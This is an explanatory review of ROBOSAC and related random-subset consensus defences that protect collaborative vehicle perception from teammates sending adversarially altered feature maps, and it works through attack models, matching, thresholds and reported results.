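# Random-subset consensus checks for multi-agent perception: how ROBOSAC and its successors work and where they fail

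## What is collaborative perception, and how can a teammate corrupt it?

In collaborative perception, vehicles or robots exchange sensor information by radio so that each can detect objects its own sensors miss. Researchers have developed it for teams of drones and for self-driving cars, which may receive data from other cars or from roadside sensor units. It also creates a security risk, because a vehicle that relies on other vehicles' data will make mistakes when that data is false. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence named ROBOSAC, in which a vehicle combines the messages of a random subset of its neighbours and keeps the result only if it agrees well enough with what the vehicle perceives alone. In the paper's terms, the vehicle running this defence is the ego vehicle, and every other agent is a teammate, either an honest collaborator or an attacker.

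The ego vehicle is waiting at a T-junction to turn left when a pedestrian steps out from behind a delivery van parked near the corner. The ego vehicle carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional point cloud, but the van blocks the pulses from reaching her. Better software would not help, because the sensor data contains no trace of her. A car on the far side of the junction can see her, and if it shares what it senses, the ego vehicle can wait. *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a similar situation, in which a row of roadside vehicles hides oncoming traffic from a car about to turn left, while other connected cars can see that traffic.

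### What a teammate can send

In early fusion, the far car sends its raw point cloud, and the ego vehicle adds those points to its own before it looks for objects. This preserves every detail but needs a lot of bandwidth. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) puts a single LiDAR frame at about 4 megabytes, so at ten frames a second each teammate would send about 40 megabytes per second.

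At the other extreme, the far car could run its own detector and send only a short list of boxes with positions, sizes and speeds. This late fusion needs little bandwidth, and the European standards body ETSI has already defined a message format for it. But merging lists cannot recover an object that every local detector missed, as Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a survey of some 400 publications. If two cars each get too few laser returns from the pedestrian for their detectors to report her, both lists leave her out, even though the pooled returns might have been enough. In a simulated dataset described in *V2X-Sim*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2022) counted on average 184 LiDAR points per labelled object from a single agent and 876 from several together.

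Intermediate fusion lies between the two. Each agent runs the first half of a neural network on its sensor data and sends the resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map. *V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020) found that vehicles can compress these maps enough to fit the available bandwidth and still detect objects accurately. Most current research uses intermediate fusion, and Li, Fang and colleagues built and tested ROBOSAC on it.

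### From feature maps to boxes

*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in stages. The ego vehicle is number 0, and its teammates are numbers 1 to n.

1. **Encode.** Agent i passes its sensor data xᵢ through an encoder E and obtains a feature map fᵢ = E(xᵢ). In the V2X-Sim benchmark the input covers a square of 64 by 64 metres, cut into cells 25 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres tall. A cell holds 1 if a laser point fell inside it and 0 if none did. The encoder turns this into a coarser grid, seen from above, with a list of numbers in each cell.
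2. **Align.** A teammate's map has the teammate at its centre. Using the relative position and heading of the two vehicles, the system shifts and rotates the map into the ego vehicle's coordinates, so that the same cell refers to the same patch of road for everyone. It may also compress the map. The result is the message mᵢ.
3. **Combine.** The ego vehicle merges its own map with the messages, cell by cell, into one fused map z. Li, Fang and colleagues used a plain average in their experiments: with five teammates, z = (f₀ + m₁ + … + m₅) / 6. Many newer systems learn how much weight to give each sender at each location.
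4. **Decode.** The second half of the network, the decoder, turns z into a list of boxes, each with a confidence score.

The ego vehicle gets the ego-only output by decoding only its own map f₀, and the fused output by decoding a map that includes teammates' messages. The fused map doesn't show what each vehicle contributed. After averaging, the value in the cell where the pedestrian stands could be due to any of six vehicles.

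### How researchers score the boxes

Researchers judge a predicted box by comparing it with a hand-labelled or simulated true box. They compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, seen from above, a predicted box for a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide might be the right size but 1 metre too far forward. The overlap is 3 × 2 = 6 square metres and the total area is 8 + 8 − 6 = 10, so the IoU is 0.6. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5 or, more strictly, 0.7, so this box passes only the looser threshold. A box half a metre too far to one side also has an IoU of 0.6, so passing at 0.7 requires quite precise placement.

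Average precision, or AP, summarizes a detector's hits and errors in one number. Suppose a scene contains four vehicles and the detector returns four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are a hit, a hit, a false alarm and a hit. The precision at each hit is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The missed vehicle contributes zero. The average over the four vehicles is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Researchers run the same calculation over thousands of frames and often report the result as a percentage.

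On this measure, honest teammates help a lot. With a common LiDAR detector called PointPillar, Xu and colleagues obtained the following scores in simulated towns:

| What teammates share | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.679 | 0.602 |
| Finished detections (late fusion) | 0.858 | 0.781 |
| Raw data (early fusion) | 0.891 | 0.800 |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion) | 0.908 | 0.815 |

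Sharing feature maps outperforms sharing the raw data they are computed from, but the comparison is not quite even. The intermediate version includes an extra learned module for weighing the senders, while the early version feeds the pooled points to an ordinary detector. The large improvement comes from going from no sharing to any sharing, and a vehicle that rejects all its teammates' data loses that improvement.

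Three datasets supply nearly all the test scenes in this line of work. Two are simulated. V2X-Sim has 100 junction scenes of 100 frames each, with two to five vehicles and one roadside unit per scene. OPV2V has 73 scenes with two to seven connected vehicles, a little under three on average. The third, DAIR-V2X, contains real recordings from one vehicle and one roadside unit. *ViCo3D* (2026), a detection paper that uses it, reports around 9,000 synchronized frames from 100 scenes. *DAIR-V2X* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reports about 15% higher AP with the roadside data than without it.

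These team sizes matter for a defence that samples subsets. DAIR-V2X offers the ego vehicle a single teammate, which leaves nothing to sample, and an average OPV2V frame offers about two. Li, Fang and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on one V2X-Sim scene with six vehicles in each frame. (The dataset's own description stops at five vehicles, so the sixth is presumably the roadside unit.)

### The attacker inside the team

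Standards for vehicle communication already provide for access control and message integrity. A digital signature proves which vehicle sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who has taken over the hardware and software of at least one participating vehicle but cannot break any cryptography. The attacker changes the data before the vehicle's software wraps and signs it, so the ego vehicle receives a false message with a valid signature. Secure hardware that protects the perception software from its owner might help, but Zhang and colleagues consider it hard to deploy and vulnerable to attacks that exploit information leaking from the chip.

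This insider can do more than an outside attacker. Wang and colleagues compare the insider with a jammer that blocks every message to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle then falls back on its own sensors, so its perception is poorer but still true. A jammer also cannot remove one particular car from what the ego vehicle perceives.

The insider also has a copy of the network it wants to fool, because a vehicle must run the shared network to take part in intermediate fusion. Security researchers call an attack that uses such knowledge a white-box attack. Tu, Wang and colleagues were the first to use this knowledge to attack shared feature maps, in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2021). They showed that an attacker who adds small, carefully computed changes to its own map can make the ego vehicle's network miss real objects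 and report many that do not exist.

The computation resembles training in reverse. A developer trains a detector by adjusting the network's weights, over and over, to reduce a measure of detection error. The attacker freezes the weights and adjusts its message instead, in whatever direction increases the error. In symbols, it looks for the change δ that maximises

L(D(A(f₀, mₐ + δ, other messages)), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ Δ,

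where mₐ is the attacker's honest message, A the combining step, D the decoder, y the true boxes and L the detection error. The bound Δ keeps the change small enough to escape simple checks for absurd values. Human inspection is no obstacle, since nobody can read a feature map by eye. Nor does the attacker need the true boxes, because the ego-only output will serve as a stand-in for y, as Li and colleagues note. Averaging over six vehicles does shrink δ to a sixth of its strength, but the attacker optimises through the average and can allow for that.

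Zhang and colleagues argued that the attack of Tu and colleagues could not work in traffic because the attacker would need every vehicle's data for the frame under attack while those messages were still on their way. In their own version, the attacker computes the change on the previous frame and shifts it to fit the next one, which leaves a full LiDAR cycle, about a tenth of a second, for the computation. Their attacks succeeded in more than 86% of trials in simulation, and they also ran them in real time on a test track with three cars, including the attacker's.

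### Three things an attacker may want

Suppose an ego vehicle has five teammates and detects 20 vehicles with its own sensors. If all five teammates are honest, the fused output might contain those 20 vehicles and six more from around the corner. If one of the five is an attacker, it could corrupt that output.

In an untargeted attack, which Tu and colleagues studied, the attacker tries to cause as many detection errors as possible. For example, 12 of the 20 vehicles might disappear and 30 phantom boxes might appear on empty road. In a targeted removal, the attacker hides one object, such as a car about to cross the ego vehicle's path, which can lead to a collision. Everything else stays the same, so the fused output still has the other 19 vehicles and all six extra ones. In an insertion, the attacker adds one false object, such as a stationary car in the lane ahead, which can trigger an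 emergency stop. Wang and colleagues add mass removal, in which the attacker removes as many objects as possible and the victim detects almost nothing.

An attacker can pursue these aims under any form of sharing. With late fusion, it edits the list of boxes. With early fusion, it has to forge physically plausible laser points, including shadows. The aims differ greatly in how far the fused output departs from the 20 vehicles that the ego vehicle found alone. The targeted removal changes one box, while the untargeted attack disrupts detections across the scene. Zhang and colleagues consider that disruption a weakness of the untargeted attack, because an effect the attacker cannot control is also hard to hide.

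### The older defence

The defence available before ROBOSAC was adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked messages and train the network to produce the right boxes from both these and honest messages. This slows training and can reduce accuracy on honest messages somewhat. A more serious problem is that developers must choose an attack algorithm to generate the examples, and the attacker can later use a different one. Li, Fang and colleagues measured a steep loss of accuracy when they switched algorithms in this way. ROBOSAC leaves the network unchanged and checks only its output boxes, so it can be used without knowing how the attacker computed δ, but it relies on the damage being large enough to show in those boxes.

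## How does ROBOSAC pick and accept a group of teammates?

ROBOSAC (Robust Collaborative Sample Consensus) adapts random sample consensus, or RANSAC, a method for data in which most values are slightly off and a few are badly wrong. Fischler and Bolles (1981) developed RANSAC in *Random Sample Consensus* to work out a camera's position from known landmarks in its photograph. Their landmark detectors made small position errors, which tend to average out, but sometimes misidentified something else as a landmark, which averaging does not correct. *SupeRANSAC* (2025) calls RANSAC the standard approach to robust estimation. Robots use it to find flat surfaces in point clouds and to align camera views, according to Martínez-Otzeta, Rodríguez-Moreno and colleagues (2022) in *RANSAC for Robotic Applications*.

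### Fitting a line when one point is wrong

Fischler and Bolles explain the method with seven points: (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (10,2). The first six lie close to the line y = x, and the seventh is a gross error. The task is to find the line, given that no valid point lies more than 0.8 units from it.

The usual technique, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. On all seven points it gives y = 1.48 + 0.16x, which is almost flat because of the distant point. Repeatedly deleting the point farthest from the line and fitting again does not fix this, because the first point deleted is (4,4), a valid one. After three deletions, all of valid points, the gross error is one of the four points left, and it lies very close to the final line.

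RANSAC begins with as little data as possible and adds to it:

1. Draw two points at random, the minimum that fixes a line, and compute the line through them.
2. Count the points within 0.8 units of that line. These are its inliers.
3. If there are enough inliers, fit a better line to all of them and stop. Otherwise draw a new pair.
4. If no pair has produced enough inliers after a set number of trials, use the line with the most inliers or report failure.

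Sampling the points (0,0) and (2,2) gives the line y = x, which has all six valid points as inliers, while (3,2) and (10,2) give y = 2, which has only three inliers. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 leave out the gross error, and Fischler and Bolles expected to find a suitable pair within two or three trials. They concluded that "averaging is not an appropriate technique to apply to an unverified data set." Li, Fang and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on a detector that averages feature maps, so without a defence it includes unverified data from its teammates in the average.

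### The procedure, step by step

In ROBOSAC, messages take the place of data points. The ego vehicle needs four settings before it starts: the attacker ratio η (the share of teammates that are attackers), the sampling budget N (the most draws it may make per frame), the consensus threshold ε, and the probability with which it wants at least one draw to be free of attackers. Li and colleagues set this probability to 0.99. Their Algorithm 1 then runs as follows on each frame:

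1. **Look alone.** The ego vehicle computes the ego-only output and stores it.
2. **Set the group size.** It computes how many teammates, s, it can draw at a time and still expect a clean subset within the budget. More attackers or a smaller budget mean a smaller s.
3. **Draw.** It picks s teammates at random.
4. **Fuse.** It computes the fused output for that group.
5. **Compare.** It pairs the boxes in the two outputs and measures how far they disagree. If the disagreement is no greater than ε, it accepts the fused output and stops.
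6. **Repeat or give up.** Otherwise it goes back to step 3. When it has spent the budget, it uses the ego-only output and does without teammates for that frame.

As printed, the algorithm falls back one draw too early, after the sixth failure when the budget is seven. This is probably a mistake, because with a budget of one the printed version would never reach the fallback, yet Li and colleagues report results for that budget.

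Li and colleagues reject the simpler approach of checking teammates one at a time because the work grows with the size of the team. If a fifth of 50 teammates are attackers, a vehicle that wants three collaborators needs about two random draws on average, while vetting everyone individually takes 50 checks. The advantage is much smaller with the five teammates in their experiments. Five individual checks and a final fusion would take six passes through the network and could admit all four honest teammates. ROBOSAC averaged between two and three draws and admitted three. Hu and colleagues also prefer random groups to individual checks, but object that ROBOSAC needs the attacker ratio in advance, which a vehicle in traffic usually doesn't know.

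### One frame at the junction

The ego vehicle at the T-junction has five teammates and detects 20 vehicles with its own sensors. One of the teammates, teammate 4, is running an untargeted attack, so η is 0.2. With a budget of seven draws, the group size s is three. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the attacker.

Suppose the first draw is teammates 1, 4 and 5. The fused output is missing 12 of the 20 vehicles and has 30 phantom boxes on empty road, so the ego vehicle rejects the group. The second draw, teammates 2, 3 and 4, also includes the attacker and fails in the same way. The third draw is teammates 1, 2 and 5. This time the fused output contains all 20 vehicles and four more from around the corner, so the ego vehicle accepts the group and stops sampling.

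On the graphics card Li and colleagues used, the ego-only output takes 17 milliseconds to compute and each fused output takes 27. This frame therefore takes about 98 milliseconds, but would have taken 44 if the first draw had been accepted.

The ego vehicle shares data to gain detections like these four extra vehicles, but they also count as disagreement with the ego-only output, so the threshold has to allow for them. Honest teammates could have supplied six extra vehicles. The ego vehicle got only four because the other two were visible only to teammate 3, which was honest but wasn't in the first group that passed.

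The three draws are also enough to identify the attacker. If the accepted group is clean, teammates 1 and 5 are honest, so only teammate 4 can have caused the first draw to fail. Algorithm 1 doesn't use this information. It keeps no record of rejected groups, so it can draw the same one twice within a frame.

### What changes from RANSAC

ROBOSAC stops at the first acceptable group, just as the original RANSAC stops at the first line with enough inliers. The textbook version in Fisher's *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm* (2002) does the same. Li and colleagues summarise RANSAC as a search for the best of several candidate fits, which makes the two methods look more different than they are.

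ROBOSAC accepts a group of teammates if the output with them agrees well enough with the ego-only output. Searching for the group with the closest agreement would make little sense, because only the ego-only output itself agrees perfectly, so the search would favour teammates that contributed the least information. Once the agreement is good enough, some remaining disagreement is welcome.

The more important change is what the vehicle compares each candidate with. RANSAC tests a line against the rest of the data and accepts a line that has many inliers. This works even when most points are wrong, as long as the wrong points are scattered. Fischler and Bolles calculated the expected number of trials for data sets in which as few as 20% of the points are good. They also estimated that five inliers beyond the initial sample give more than 95% confidence in the line, assuming that any given point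 has less than a 50% chance of fitting a wrong line.

Coordinated attackers can mislead RANSAC because it chooses the model that the most points support. If seven false points lie on one line and six true points on another, RANSAC may well return the false line. ROBOSAC does not count supporters. It fixes its reference, the ego-only output, before the first draw, so five attackers who send the same false information have no more influence than one. Li and colleagues tested a team in which four of the five teammates were attackers and the ego vehicle drew one teammate at a time. ROBOSAC reached agreement after 4.73 draws on average and always stayed within the calculated limit of 21.

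The drawback of this protection is that the whole check depends on the ego vehicle's own view. If dirt covers its sensor or a van blocks it, honest teammates cannot override the poor reference, however many there are. The comparison shows one extra box whether the car behind the van is real or a phantom.

Unlike RANSAC, which draws the smallest possible sample because a small one is more likely to be clean, ROBOSAC draws as many teammates as its budget allows, because each honest one may see something new. RANSAC then adds every other point that fits, but ROBOSAC never enlarges the group it has accepted. Testing another teammate takes another pass through the network, whereas testing another point in line fitting takes one subtraction.

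When ROBOSAC's search fails, it falls back on the ego-only output, which uses no data from teammates. RANSAC, by contrast, may return the best line it has found, which can still be wrong. The vehicle loses the benefit of sharing for that frame, but under the paper's assumptions, an attacker who makes every sampled group fail does no more harm than one who jams communication.

### What the check takes for granted

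Li and colleagues assume a fixed attacker ratio. They first treat it as known, and later add a method for estimating it. The attackers in their setting know the shared network and the ego vehicle's viewpoint.

ROBOSAC's most important assumption is that a small change to a message produces a large change in the boxes. Li and colleagues write that most existing attacks behaved this way. They acknowledge that future attacks might change both the message and the output only subtly, but say they knew of none. The targeted removals that Zhang and colleagues described in the same year come close to this.

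The mathematics also depends on this assumption. The 0.99 is the probability that at least one of the draws contains no attacker. It is a probability of safe perception only if the comparison rejects every group with an attacker and accepts every clean one. According to the paper's summary of the procedure, the vehicle checks for agreement and then uses the fused output "if there are no attackers", but the check shows only that the boxes did not change very much.

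### How often the vehicle has to check

Running the full procedure on every frame is slow, so Li and colleagues distinguish two situations. In a **static team**, the ego vehicle has the same teammates throughout. Once it finds a group that passes, it keeps using that group in later frames and ignores suspected attackers. In a **dynamic team**, teammates come and go, so the vehicle can't rely on earlier judgements and has to run ROBOSAC on every frame.

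In a shortcut tested for dynamic teams, the vehicle skips the ego-only pass and instead compares the fused output with its own output from the previous frame. The table shows results with one attacker among five teammates, three teammates per draw and a budget of seven draws. AP is in per cent, and the success rate is the share of frames in which the vehicle found an acceptable group within the budget.

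| Arrangement | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 | Frames per second | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static team | 78.8 | 76.5 | 36.8 | not given |
| Dynamic team, compared with ego-only output | 77.5 | 74.9 | 14.2 | 0.98 |
| Dynamic team, compared with previous frame | 75.8 | 73.6 | 19.2 | 0.85 |

With a static team, the vehicle processes 36.8 frames a second, or about 27 milliseconds per frame. That is the time for a single fused pass, so the vehicle hardly checks anything after the first few frames. This is safe only if attackers attack from the start. An attacker that sends honest messages until the vehicle has chosen its group, then sends false ones, faces no further check. Assuming a fixed attacker ratio excludes this attack in theory, but nothing prevents it in real traffic.

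The static team's lead in accuracy is too small to support a firm conclusion. All these figures come from one vehicle in one 100-frame scene. The results for static and dynamic teams are averages of ten runs, but other tests in the paper, apparently with the same settings as the dynamic team, give APs at IoU 0.7 ranging from 74.7 to 76.1. That spread is nearly as wide as the 1.6-point gap between the two teams. The difference in speed is far too large to be noise.

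### The previous frame as a reference

Comparing with the previous frame saves about 18 milliseconds per frame, almost exactly the time the ego-only pass takes, but the vehicle finds no acceptable group in 15% of frames instead of 2%. Li and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, and the loss of 1.3 to 1.7 points of AP is modest. They do not explain the failures, but motion is a likely cause. The dataset has five frames a second, so a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 2.8 metres between frames. If the car is 4 metres long, its old and new boxes have an IoU of only about 0.2 unless the software shifts the old box forward first. Without that shift, the movement of traffic alone can make an honest group fail.

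The older output does have an advantage as a reference, because it can include cars around the corner that the ego-only output cannot. If the vehicle accepted an honest group a moment ago, those cars are already in the reference, so a group that reports them again agrees with it. But the reference is only as trustworthy as the last decision. If an attacker's phantom car passes the check once, it becomes part of the reference for the next frame, and an honest group that leaves it out agrees with the reference slightly less. An ego-only output doesn't carry errors forward like this, because the vehicle computes it afresh each time.

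Later researchers have nevertheless taken up the idea. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a defence in which the ego vehicle takes its reference from the last frame it judged free of attack. It then puts the most suspicious teammates in one group and the rest in another, and compares each group's fused output with that reference. It uses the results to update its estimate of how many attackers there are, so evidence that Algorithm 1 would discard after each frame helps to form the groups in the next.

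## How is agreement measured, and what does the threshold decide?

Before the ego vehicle can measure how much two outputs disagree, it has to work out which boxes refer to the same object, because the outputs have no shared identifiers for them. Li and colleagues pair the boxes by overlap using the Hungarian algorithm, a general method for assignment problems that Kuhn published in 1955.

### Pairing the boxes

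Suppose three 4-metre-long cars are parked in a row with half-metre gaps. The ego-only output places them correctly, as boxes A, B and C. In the fused output, a teammate's error about its own position has moved all three boxes 2.4 metres back along the row, and they are labelled P, Q and R. The table gives the IoU of every pair.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
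| C | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Taking the largest overlaps first gives the wrong pairing here. It pairs A with Q and B with R, which leaves C to be paired with P, at the opposite end of the row. The three overlaps add up to 0.62. Pairing each car with its own shifted box gives 0.75, the highest total of the six possible pairings.

A computer can easily try six pairings, but 20 boxes on each side allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The Hungarian algorithm avoids trying them all. Subtracting the same amount from every entry in a row or column changes the total of every complete pairing equally, so the best pairing stays the best. On the parked cars it works as follows:

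1. **Turn overlaps into costs.** The cost of a pair is 1 − IoU, which gives the rows (0.75, 0.69, 1), (1, 0.75, 0.69) and (1, 1, 0.75).
2. **Create zeros.** Subtract the smallest entry in each row from that row, then do the same for each column. The rows become (0, 0, 0.31), (0.25, 0.06, 0) and (0.19, 0.25, 0).
3. **Look for a complete pairing made of zeros.** There is none yet, because B and C both have their only zero under R.
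4. **Create another zero.** Subtract 0.06 from rows B and C and add 0.06 to column R. The rows are now (0, 0, 0.37), (0.19, 0, 0) and (0.13, 0.19, 0).
5. **Look again.** A–P, B–Q and C–R are all zeros. No entry is negative, so no other pairing can cost less.

### From pairs to one number

The best pairing of the parked cars is still a poor match, with an average IoU of 0.25. A vehicle that counted only pairs with an IoU of at least 0.5 would find no matches. The result therefore depends on how the vehicle turns pairs into a matching score. Li and colleagues say only that they use the IoU between two sets of boxes after Hungarian matching. They don't specify how to combine the pairs or how to treat unmatched boxes.

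One possible score is the share of the ego vehicle's own boxes that have a match in the fused output. Another is the shared fraction, the number of matched objects divided by the number of distinct objects across both outputs. It applies the idea of IoU to lists of objects instead of areas.

At the T-junction, the accepted group added four vehicles to the ego vehicle's own 20. At a busier moment, an honest group might add eight. The table compares these cases with the untargeted attack, which removed 12 vehicles and added 30 phantoms.

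| Fused output | Share of ego boxes matched | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest group, 4 new vehicles | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/24 = 0.83 |
| Honest group, 8 new vehicles | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/28 = 0.71 |
| Untargeted attack | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/50 = 0.16 |

Eight new boxes cut the shared fraction to 0.71, whether they are correct detections or phantoms. The fraction of ego boxes that are matched stays at 1.00 in both cases, because new boxes don't enter the calculation.

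A minimum shared fraction also limits how many extra detections a vehicle can accept, in proportion to how many it already has. If the minimum is 0.7, an ego vehicle that detects 20 vehicles can gain at most eight more. If a lorry blocks most of its view and it detects only five, it needs more help but can gain at most two.

### What ε = 0.3 means

In Algorithm 1, the vehicle accepts a group if the difference d between the two outputs is at most ε, which Li and colleagues set to 0.3. But they also say that d is an IoU, and a high IoU means close agreement. Taken literally, the rule would reject the honest group, with an IoU of 0.71, and accept the attacked one, with an IoU of 0.16. They can't have run the check this way, because their results were good.

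The simplest repair is to treat d as 1 minus the matching score. ε is then a limit on disagreement, and 0.3 means that the score must be at least 0.7. This fits the wording of Li and colleagues, who call d a "difference measure" and write that a lower threshold tolerates less departure from the ego-only output. It also fits Wang and colleagues, who describe ROBOSAC as accepting a result when more than 70% of objects match the local detections. They give 70% only as an example, but they ran the official implementation with its authors' settings, so their description deserves some weight.

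Alternatively, the inequality in Algorithm 1 may be the wrong way round, and ε may be a minimum score. The check would then be much looser. With a minimum shared fraction of 0.3, an ego vehicle with 20 detections could accept 46 new ones. The untargeted attack would still fail, with a score of 0.16. But if the score counted only the ego vehicle's own boxes, the same attack would score 0.40, which would pass a minimum of 0.3 but fail a minimum of 0.7.

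### What the threshold tests show

Li and colleagues varied the threshold ε from 0.1 to 0.5, again with one attacker among five teammates and a budget of seven draws. Performance was similar throughout, and they concluded that the method is not sensitive to ε.

| ε | Success rate | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 | AP expected if failed frames use ego-only output (IoU 0.5 / 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
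| 0.1 | 0.96 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 77.4 / 75.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.7 / 75.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 78.0 / 76.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 76.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 / 75.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 76.1 / 73.9 |

Most of the variation in the success rate could be chance. Even a perfect comparison would fail in about 3% of frames, because all seven draws can include the attacker. Over the 100 frames of the test scene, chance could easily produce rates between 0.95 and 1.00, but it is unlikely to explain the fall to 0.87.

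If ε is the maximum disagreement allowed, that fall is hard to explain, because any group that passes at 0.3 also passes at 0.5, and the vehicle should run out of draws less often at 0.5. If ε is a minimum score, 0.5 is the strictest setting in the table, and some honest groups fail because they add too many new vehicles.

The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The last column is an average, weighted by success rate, of two results that Li and colleagues measured separately: an AP of 78.0 and 76.0 with three honest teammates, and of 63.5 and 60.1 with none. AP does not average exactly this way, but for the comparison with the previous frame, which had a success rate of 0.85, the calculation gives exactly the reported values of 75.8 and 73.6. It also reproduces both values at ε = 0.5, which suggests that the vehicle fell back on its own sensors in the 13% of frames that failed.

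The lowest setting, ε = 0.1, is just as hard to reconcile with reading ε as a limit on disagreement. If the score is the shared fraction, this limit would require a score of at least 0.9, so a vehicle with 20 detections could gain only two more. Three honest teammates improved AP by 14.5 points, which suggests that they often contributed more than that, yet the success rate was 0.96.

The success rate could also fall at 0.5 because the threshold is too loose and lets attackers in, since Li and colleagues define success in one passage as finding three teammates that are free of attackers. However, if the 13% of failed frames were as bad as undefended ones, AP would be about 73.0 and 71.2, well below the reported 76.1 and 73.9. Attacks that only just pass may do less harm, so this calculation is not conclusive. On balance, the numbers fit a minimum score better, while the paper's wording fits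 a limit on disagreement better. Checking how the released code computes d would show which is correct.

The results may also be insensitive to ε only for the attack tested. The threshold tests appear to use projected gradient descent (PGD), in which the attacker improves its message over 15 small steps, because the row for ε = 0.3 is identical to the paper's row for that attack. The attack is untargeted and changes much of the output. If attacked groups score around 0.05 and honest ones around 0.8, almost any threshold between them will give the same result. Removing a single object leaves no such gap, so we cannot tell from these tests which threshold, if any, would catch it.

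### A score based on the ego vehicle's boxes

Hu, Tao and colleagues, in *CP-Guard*, proposed a different measure of agreement called collaborative consistency loss, or CCLoss. They designed it for segmentation, in which the network labels each patch of ground as road, vehicle, pavement and so on instead of drawing boxes. In CP-uniGuard, the successor to that system, Hu and colleagues added a version for boxes. It begins with a cost for each pair:

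cost = [max(p − p′, 0) + φ(1 − IoU)] / (1 + φ)

Here p is the detector's confidence in the ego-only box and p′ its confidence in the fused box. The first term measures any loss of confidence, and is zero if teammates make the detector more confident. The second term measures how little the boxes overlap, and φ sets its weight. Dividing by 1 + φ keeps the cost between 0 and 1.

With φ = 1, if confidence in a car falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and its two boxes have an IoU of 0.8, the cost is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. If the fused output has fewer boxes than the ego-only output, the vehicle adds empty boxes, with zero confidence and zero overlap, until the counts match. A car paired with an empty box has a cost of (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95. Hu and colleagues give the cost of an empty box as p + φ, without dividing by 2. Their formula would raise the cost in this example to 1.9 and could push the final score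 below zero.

The vehicle then computes the score in three steps:

1. Within each class, such as cars or pedestrians, it uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the lowest total cost, then averages that cost over the ego vehicle's boxes.
2. It averages the results over the classes, so a class with one pedestrian counts as much as a class with 19 cars.
3. It subtracts the result from 1.

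A CCLoss of 1 therefore means perfect agreement, despite the word "loss", and the threshold is a minimum. The printed algorithms for both CP-Guard and CP-uniGuard accept a group with a high score, as the text specifies, but mistakenly accept a single teammate with a low one. Followed literally, that step would admit an attacker tested alone and exclude an honest teammate. The error is presumably a misprint, but it repeats ROBOSAC's confusion over the direction of the test.

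The formula is also undefined for any class in which the ego vehicle detects nothing. If the only pedestrian is hidden behind the delivery van, computing the average for pedestrians means dividing by zero, so a working program has to skip the class or assign it a value.

### What happens to extra boxes

CCLoss averages over the ego vehicle's boxes, so it does not penalise extra boxes in the fused output. A group that preserves all 20 of the ego vehicle's detections and adds eight correct ones scores 1.00, which means honest collaborators are not penalised for finding objects the ego vehicle missed. However, the score would also be 1.00 if the group added 30 false detections instead.

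Phantoms can raise the score of an attack that removes vehicles. Suppose 12 of 20 vehicles disappear, the other eight stay unchanged, every box has a confidence of 0.9, and φ is 1. Without phantoms, the missing vehicles pair with empty boxes at a matching cost of 0.95 each, so the score is 1 − (12 × 0.95) / 20 = 0.43. With 30 phantoms elsewhere on the road, the missing vehicles pair with phantoms instead. Their overlap is still zero, but the confidences match, so the matching cost falls to 0.5 per pair and the score rises to 0.70. A larger φ shrinks this effect because the cost then depends mostly on overlap, and both scores approach 0.40.

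Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated attackers might place false objects in the ego vehicle's blind spots without being caught. Under the box formula, a false object on open road in full view of the ego vehicle's sensors can also go undetected, because adding it does not change the score as long as the existing boxes stay the same.

The segmentation version does penalise additions. For each class, it divides the overlap between the two maps by the sum of their areas, with weights that stop common classes from dominating. If the ego vehicle marks 20 cells as vehicles and the fused map marks the same 20 plus eight more, the score for that class is 20/48, or 0.42, when the network is fully certain about every cell. Two identical maps score 20/40, or 0.50, the formula's maximum. Hu and colleagues, however, say that similar maps score close to 1.

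CP-Guard sets the threshold for this score at 0.08, which is low even for a score with a maximum of 0.5. For the vehicle class alone, if the ego vehicle marks 20 cells, a fused map could mark those 20 plus 210 others and still reach 0.08.

### Does CCLoss work better than IoU?

CP-uniGuard compares the box version of CCLoss with two standard losses for training detectors, one based on IoU and the other, smooth L1, on differences between box coordinates. The table also gives the paper's reference results for a vehicle without attackers, a vehicle on its own, and an undefended vehicle under a PGD attack.

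| Measure or reference case | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All teammates honest | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| CCLoss | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| IoU loss | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| Smooth L1 | 49.6 | 48.8 |
| No defence | 44.2 | 43.7 |

With IoU loss, the vehicle did only slightly better than it would have alone, as if the check had rejected nearly every group. With smooth L1, it did much worse than alone, so the check must have let attacks through. A badly placed threshold could explain both results. The three measures use different scales, so a threshold that suits one may be useless for another, but Hu and colleagues do not say what threshold they used for each.

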